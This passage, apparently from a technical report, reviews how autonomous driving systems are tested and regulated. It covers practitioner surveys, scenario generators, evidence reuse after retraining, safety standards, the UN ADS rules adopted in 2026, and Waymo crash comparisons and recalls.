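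Another problem, according to a senior engineer, is that a trained network can behave differently after it is converted to fit the car's computer. In the conversion, engineers may store the network's weights less precisely or remove some of them. Laboratory results for the original network may therefore not hold for the one in the car, so teams repeat their simulations after the conversion.

### How two surveys compare

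Lou's team surveyed developers and interviewed ten of them. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, longer survey with 107 questions.

| | Lou and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 1,978 | 5,200, plus 10 people in a pilot |
| Responses analysed | 100 | 100 |
| Respondents at research institutes | 54% | 59% |
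| Working on modular systems | 69% | 80% |
| Working on end-to-end systems | 31% | 20% |
| Most common needs | Help with labelling data (68%), finding unexpected situations (63%), building complex scenarios (51%), faster testing (48%) | More varied rare situations (59%), a smaller gap between simulation and reality (51%), better test criteria (30%), defences against attacks (26%) |

The difference between 31% and 20% is not good evidence that end-to-end systems became less common. Even two random samples of 100 would differ this much by chance about 7% of the time. These samples were not random, because both teams recruited partly through personal contacts and public GitHub addresses. Liao's team also asked people who knew both kinds of system to choose one.

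The needs are hard to compare too. Lou's respondents rated four needs that had come up in the interviews, while the later survey's percentages are shares of answers to open questions. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 73 answers from 27 people, so one person's opinion could count several times. Data labelling may be missing from the later list because the survey asked different questions, so its absence doesn't mean the problem was solved.

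Rare situations rank high in both surveys, although Lou and colleagues had already found that researchers paid more attention to this need than to the other three. One of their interviewees said that the team's car had trouble seeing the lane lines at sunset on a Californian motorway, a problem nobody had expected when planning the scenario tests.

In Liao's survey, 39 of the 80 respondents with modular systems tested only individual modules, 20 tested only the whole system and 21 did both. Among those who tested modules, 70% worked on perception, 65% on planning and 27% on control. Black-box testing was the most common approach among whole-system testers, at 90%, and 60% of module testers used it.

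Most respondents were fairly satisfied with their methods. About 79% of the ratings for perception testing were positive, compared with 63% for control, and only 5% of respondents said that whole-system testing sometimes fell short. One respondent complained that whole-system tests make it easy to see a failure but not which part caused it. Another warned that a car can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard and often, which annoys passengers and risks a collision from behind.

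### What one carmaker asked for

In *From Research to Practice*, Song and colleagues started with practitioners' questions and then looked for papers that might answer them. The paper does not name the carmaker where the work took place, but two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, rated each one from 1 to 5.

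Two questions about end-to-end systems scored highest, both averaging 4.40. One was how the choice between modular and end-to-end designs affects testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The next highest were the credibility of simulators (4.20) and how to adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end designs (4.00). Six general questions about completeness and coverage scored between 2.80 and 3.40.

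Only five people rated the questions, so the rankings could easily change. One more point from one rater would have tied the simulator question for first place.

For the question about designs, the team screened 1,230 distinct records and kept only the 16 papers mentioned earlier on generating dangerous scenarios. These papers help a developer find failures, but they do not explain how a test strategy should change when a system no longer has separate modules. For the question about completeness, the team kept only one of 159 records, SAFR-AV.

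These counts probably make the shortage look worse than it is. The review was meant to be quick, not exhaustive, and the team excluded papers that did not explicitly target end-to-end systems. That rule can leave out coverage measures such as PhysCov, which work with any design.

The team then presented the 17 papers to 21 practitioners in a workshop. The table gives their reactions to ten of the scenario generators.

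| Method | What it offers | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| EpiTESTER | A search that temporarily fixes the less important parameters | Highly useful for managing their growing scenario database |
| CCTest | The hardest conflicts that a car could still handle | Highly valuable, because versions differ most near the limits of safety |
| MARL-OT | Surrounding vehicles that learn to create danger together | Highly relevant to their move towards traffic that reacts to the car |
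| Driving into Danger | A pattern on a pedestrian's clothing that misleads the car | Highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours hide a pedestrian partly or entirely |
| Subset simulation | Estimates of how likely rare failures are | Similar techniques already in use, but many parameters make them difficult |
| AutoFuzz | A search for varied traffic violations | Promising, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that it cannot freely change |
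| SafeMVDrive | Videos of dangerous traffic from several cameras | Promising, but hard to fit into existing tools |
| MORLOT | Learned changes to the surroundings that make the car break a requirement | Hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| UniAda | Small pixel changes that mislead steering and acceleration | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record such images |
| STCLocker | Deadlocks between several automated vehicles | Less urgent than collisions |

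The practitioners considered most of the work relevant, and they preferred methods that learn from real traffic or otherwise keep scenarios plausible. Their reaction to MORLOT is a reason for caution about its good results in CARLA, because a violation is of little use to a developer who can't tell whether the situation could happen. However, their opinions were based on presentations rather than trials of the tools, and another company with better simulation software might have found AutoFuzz easy to adopt.

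### When there are no modules to test

In a modular system, developers can test a new perception module on old recordings. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) gives the example of a new traffic-light detector. A driving recording contains the camera images and the old detector's outputs, so the tester can run the new detector on the same images and compare the results. If the old detector reported red and the new one reports green, someone should look at the image. This needs no simulator, and people have to label only the images on which the detectors disagree.

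An end-to-end network may not output the colour of the light. Suppose the car in a recording approaches a red light behind a stopped van. The retrained network plans to stop, as before, but the tester cannot tell whether it is stopping for the light or only for the van. If retraining has damaged its ability to recognise red lights, the fault will appear only in a scenario where the light is the only reason to stop. The tester therefore needs many more whole-system scenarios, and most will have to come from a simulator with convincing images. That may partly explain why the carmaker's staff rated simulator credibility so highly.

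Of the 20 respondents in Liao's survey who worked on end-to-end systems, 16 tested speed control, 11 steering and 8 the planned path. Half used grey-box testing, which requires partial access to the system. Liao and colleagues suggest this may mean checking signals between layers of the network or estimating which parts of the input influenced the output. None of the 20 reported white-box testing, the category that includes neuron coverage. Four said their methods sometimes fell short, the most negative result for any group.

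Researchers tended to call end-to-end systems simpler because they have fewer interfaces to test, while people responsible for deployment found them harder to debug and validate. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) similarly lists fewer components as an advantage and weak interpretability as a challenge.

### Which evidence still counts after retraining

The carmaker's practitioners also asked how to reuse safety evidence across rapid retraining and over-the-air updates (sent wirelessly to cars already on the road). They rated this question 3.80 out of 5.

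*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the classic method of regression testing for ordinary code, which traces dependencies in the source code and repeats every test that an edit could affect. Retraining a perception network may change no source code, yet it can affect every test that uses a camera image, so a cautious selection by this method would repeat nearly every test.

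Comparing the overall accuracy of two versions is cheaper but can hide new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) therefore measures negative flips, the inputs that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong:

Negative flip rate = negative flips / all test inputs

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives an example in which retraining raised a network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99% but also introduced new errors. On 10,000 images, the number of errors would fall from 230 to 100. The total would be the same whether the new network corrected 130 errors and added none, or corrected all 230 and made 100 new ones. The negative flip rate, which is the share of images that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, would be 0 in the first case and 1% in the second. Few developers would consider the second update an improvement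 if all 100 new errors involved cyclists at dusk.

Errors in the testing software can also change the results. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of world models (networks that predict how a scene will develop), reports that its own scoring program had included meaningless zeros in an average. Fixing this changed the labels of 11 tests, eight of which switched between correct in every configuration and wrong in every configuration. A developer who corrects a scoring program therefore has to rescore the old version of a model before comparing it with the new one.

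If there isn't time to repeat every simulation, the developer can run only the most promising ones. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that favours varied roads and tests that took little time in earlier runs. The shape of a road stays the same when the network changes, so this information remains usable after an update. The *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) compared tools that select simulation tests likely to expose a fault in a self-driving car. Such tools are useful, but the tests that fail often are not necessarily those most affected by an update, and a scenario that the old version always passed may be the best place to look for new faults.

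Other researchers track which parts of a safety case an update affects. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case for perception whose structure depends on the task, not on the particular network. After retraining, the developer has to recheck the limits on the network's errors but can keep the structure and the test datasets. The datasets stay useful only if nobody has trained the network on them or repeatedly adjusted it to do well on them.

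In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a program can find the evidence that a change has made invalid. Their example is an emergency braking system for a factory vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that first repeats the checks directly affected by a change, and repeats the checks that depend on them only if the results have changed. Such tools save the most work when a change affects a small part of the system. They save less when an end-to-end network is retrained, because almost every test result depends on the network.

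Road miles are the most expensive evidence to collect again. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) argues that counting all the old miles after a change in context leads to overconfidence, while discarding them wastes information. Its method combines old and new evidence and gives a deliberately cautious result where the developer's prior beliefs are uncertain.

As a simplified example, suppose an updated car has either the human death rate or three times that rate. A developer who starts out considering the two equally likely needs about 135 million miles without a death to become 95% confident in the lower rate. If evidence from the old version justifies starting at 90% confidence, about 34 million miles are enough. But a car with three times the human rate would drive those 34 million miles without a death about a third of the time, so the developer needs a good reason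 to start at 90%.

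## What standards and regulators ask for

A company satisfied with its own tests may still have to convince outsiders. Industry standards describe the evidence an assessor would expect, and national laws determine whether the car may be sold.

### Standards for faults, limitations and AI

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and levels closer to D require stricter methods.

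Neural networks fit this scheme badly, partly because many of the unit-testing methods don't carry over. Salay and colleagues also objected to the standard's definition of a hazard, which requires a malfunction. A driver who has watched a learned lane-keeping system work well for months may stop looking at the road, which is dangerous even if the system works exactly as designed. The researchers recommended widening the definition to include harm from such interactions between people and the vehicle.

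After a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden about neural networks for perception, Borg and colleagues similarly concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of such networks. They recommended testing whole systems in simulation and adding a "safety cage", a separate monitor that can override the network, for instance when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The workshops took place in only one country and before the standard's second edition came out in 2018, but that edition did not add rules for trained networks either.

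ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault. For example, low sun might wash out the camera image and cause the network to miss a pedestrian, even though every component meets its specification. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Tests on listed scenarios can address the known hazards. The developer also has to search for unknown ones, for example with long drives or randomised simulations, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

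ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers how to write safety requirements for an AI component, how to choose and check its data, and how to argue that its remaining errors are tolerable.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists topics the safety case must address, but the manufacturer chooses the tests and the pass marks.

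None of these four documents requires a particular neural-network coverage criterion or a minimum percentage. The coverage criteria in ISO 26262 are for code. A required percentage would probably have been of little use, since neuron-level coverage has predicted faults poorly. But without one, an assessor has to judge each manufacturer's evidence individually, which takes expertise that few people have.

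The research only partly helps assessors. Tambon and colleagues sorted 217 papers on certification, published from 2015 to 2020, into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. They found that researchers mostly studied these topics separately and used too narrow a range of datasets and models, and they called for closer links between universities and industry. For example, one team might prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's output, while another might show how to tell when a network's output is uncertain. An assessor needs both results for the same network, on images from the roads where the car will drive.

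### One safety argument from claim to test

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The method has six stages: defining the component's role, then justifying its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in the larger system.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that makes emergency stops for pedestrians, and published the software and the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A safety cage rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

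A shortened version of the argument runs as follows:

1. SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. For that to be true, the network must recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar estimates less than 4 seconds to a collision.
3. The team turned this into measurable targets. One is that the network recognises at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
4. They generated images in the simulator to represent the ODD, and kept some of them for testing.
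5. They ran the network on the test images and checked the results against the targets, both overall and for groups such as children and people who were running.
6. They ran the complete system in closed loop, with pedestrians and with simple geometric shapes that should not make it brake.

The link between steps 2 and 3 is weak. At ten images a second, the network has about 40 chances to recognise a pedestrian in the last 4 seconds. If it missed the pedestrian in each image independently with a probability of 7%, it would miss all five images in a given run only about once in 600,000 times. But the misses may all involve the same kind of person. In the worst case, the network recognises 93% of pedestrians in every image and the other 7% in none, and the car never brakes for that 7%. The team added a target for consecutive images to guard against this, but that target can reveal the problem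 only for the kinds of people in the test set.

Step 5 also depends on the number of tests. Suppose a network recognises the pedestrian in 940 of 1,000 independent test images. The 95% confidence interval for its true recognition rate is about 92.5% to 95.5%, so the developer has not shown that it reaches 93%. Images from the same simulated walk across the road resemble each other, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

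The training images, test images and closed-loop runs all came from the simulator, so the evidence is weakest on what happens outside it. That is reasonable for a demonstrator, but for a car on sale, an assessor would want to know how often people step in front of it on real roads and whether the network recognises them there. The published safety case is still useful because readers can examine each step, which they can rarely do with a company's own safety case.

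### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first worldwide rules for ADSs. The rules are set out in UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which share a technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal overview of the drafts, both cover systems at level 3 and above. Driver assistance stays under separate rules.

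Together with that overview, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the main requirements:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, and auditors check it.
- It must write a safety case, which an authority or assessor reviews.
- Its simulation tools must meet criteria for credibility.
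- It must also test on tracks and on real roads.
- After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. The vehicles need a recorder for safety-relevant data.

The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter benchmark than the one Kalra and Paddock used, because national death rates include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because no crash database identifies the competent and careful drivers. A draft amendment to the guidance treats this driver as a general concept, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Each manufacturer would be expected to explain how it determined and applied the concept, so two manufacturers could use different benchmarks.

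The draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). They do not prescribe a list of tests that every car must pass, and the law firm Sidley found no single performance figure in the draft GTR (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

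This approach suits self-driving technology because a robotaxi and a motorway system need different tests. It also relies heavily on the people who review the safety case. The United Kingdom has since pointed out that some requirements in the UN Regulation have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions have no matching requirement.

### How the draft guidance treats testing

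A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the rules, without adding obligations. It addresses several problems that researchers have studied, but it rarely gives numbers.

On coverage, GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal from April 2026. The proposal lists four things to consider, along with how they depend on each other: the operating environment, the driving skills the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of them is enough alone. For example, a manufacturer might have tested every type of scenario but run all the cut-ins on dry roads. The list resembles coverage of driving situations and includes nothing about activity inside a neural network.

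A late amendment to the GTR requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Results from a simulator that assumes the tyres never slide could then count as evidence about ordinary lane keeping but not about emergency swerves on ice. The requirement works only if the manufacturer knows about the limitation, and the paired tests on physical cars showed that some differences appear only when somebody runs the same test both in simulation and on a physical car.

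Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. The assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation. The tests can be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A test outside the ODD can show whether the car detects conditions in which it should not be driving, such as fog when the system is approved only for clear weather.

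One proposal calls for an analysis of the cause of any collision involving the car during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the automated driving system (ADS) contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it dealt with the problem. The rule is sensible for individual crashes, but it doesn't measure how many similar ones the tests missed.

The drafters were less consistent about sample sizes. In the revised text, they ask manufacturers to justify the choice and number of scenarios used to test how the system falls back to a safe state, but drop the references to statistical methods. For tests with human participants, they encourage manufacturers to use a calculation to explain the number of people. They also ask manufacturers to include a range of likely users, not only engineers.

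Regulators have not settled how to treat end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed identifying the problems these systems raise, discussing whether they need their own requirements, and then amending the rules if necessary. The problems it named were limited insight into the system's decisions, failures that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding causes after an accident. The group that will continue the work has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so the current rules may apply unchanged to these systems for several years.

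In the same month, the Netherlands suggested another approach, in which manufacturers would have an audited management system for AI that covers data, training, testing and changes to the model. The proposal aims to avoid both special AI tests for each product and a new approval for every model update. That would spare developers much of the repetition that retraining causes, but it would also mean relying on the company's procedures to catch an update that makes the car worse.

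### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on the date because there are two documents with different legal effects. UN News expected the framework to enter into force in roughly one month. Instead, about a month after the vote, the UN Regulation reached the Secretary-General, who circulated it to the member countries on 30 July 2026.

Under the United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the UN Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at once, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the Regulation from that date.

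The June vote established the GTR, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so reports the reason.

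The UN Regulation is due to take effect in January 2027 unless too many countries object, while the GTR has no common effective date. Electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that countries use the framework to issue their own approvals. Neither document is therefore enough by itself to put a driverless car on the road.

The guidance will probably arrive after the UN Regulation takes effect, so the first manufacturers to apply may have to work from a draft. The earliest vote on the guidance is in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

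### How four jurisdictions compare

| | Legal position | Approach to testing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval in force since 2022, with a limit on numbers for most uses | Manufacturer's safety documentation plus a minimum set of traffic scenarios |
| China | Mandatory national standard from 1 July 2027 | Follows the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions |
| United States | No federal safety rule for ADSs as of May 2026 | Voluntary guidance, with mandatory crash reports |
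| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in effect | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |

In type approval, an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Countries that use this system can recognise each other's approvals under the UN Regulation. The United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the authorities step in afterwards if they find a problem. This difference is one reason there are two UN documents.

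At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described how the country's national rule relates to the draft GTR (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The extra detail in the Chinese rule could help manufacturers know in advance what they have to pass, but a safety case written for the UN Regulation may not be enough for China.

The United States is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving systems. Its road-safety agency opened the subject for public comment on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. The agency's list of possible chapters includes safety cases and advanced testing methods. The UK government said in June 2025 that it aimed to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

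The EU's 2022 rules combine the two ways of regulating. Their preamble requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, because performance requirements and tests are not enough for such complex systems. The rules also include a minimum set of traffic scenarios for testing, according to a UK government summary.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March, contains a good example of detailed tests. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. The amendment sets the requirements for lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user.

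The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the car must avoid every collision with anything that crosses or stands in its path in the direction of driving. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 8.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but less than 2 metres from 10 km/h. The rules require the manufacturer to choose a speed that suits the parking area, so it has good reason to set a much lower speed if the car will drive past rows of parked vehicles.

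The tests place an object on the car's route in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend, at the top of a ramp or in the middle of the parking space. The car must stop, then continue once the way is clear. In other tests, objects cross its path or another vehicle claims the right of way. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

However, the rules base the choice of test object on what the car can detect rather than on the people found in car parks. They call for the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system is able to detect and react to. On a literal reading, a car that cannot detect a crawling toddler could take the test with a larger child, though the authority can require additional conditions and would presumably object.

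### What crash data add after release

Monitoring after release can use near-crashes as well as crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of ordinary drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

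Both measures are informative, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still come from normal driving. The data are also from human drivers, and an automated car might keep a generous distance from the vehicle ahead but still fail to recognise a stop sign.

The best-known crash comparison for a driverless fleet comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues examined all of Waymo's driving with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. They counted crashes from the reports that companies must send to the US road-safety agency, and compared Waymo's crash rates with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places.

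Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Injury crashes of this kind were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

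These are large differences, and chance is an unlikely explanation for them. Other objections are harder to dismiss:

- Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage.
- Police never hear about many minor human crashes. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and the size of the advantage depends partly on that estimate.
- The miles come from a few American cities with little snow.
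- The software changed during the period, so the average may not describe the current version.
- The benchmark includes bad drivers. A fleet can beat it without being as safe as the competent and careful driver in the UN rules.

The data also cover too few miles to compare death rates. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles would lead to about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

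Comparisons like this depend on public crash reports. In 2026 NHTSA asked to keep collecting them for another three years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. This reduces the work for companies, but it may leave researchers with fewer reports of minor crashes, which are the crashes that happen often enough to show a change between software versions.

A recall can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in an average. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck kept facing different directions. It updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024 and filed a recall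 for 444 vehicles the following month.

Even a list of scenarios with an entry for "vehicle under tow" might well have missed this one. The second crash matters as much as the first because every car with the same software has the same weakness, whereas two human drivers would probably not have misjudged the truck in the same way. Such faults can also occur in familiar situations. In December 2025 Waymo filed another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, a situation that American driving rules cover explicitly.
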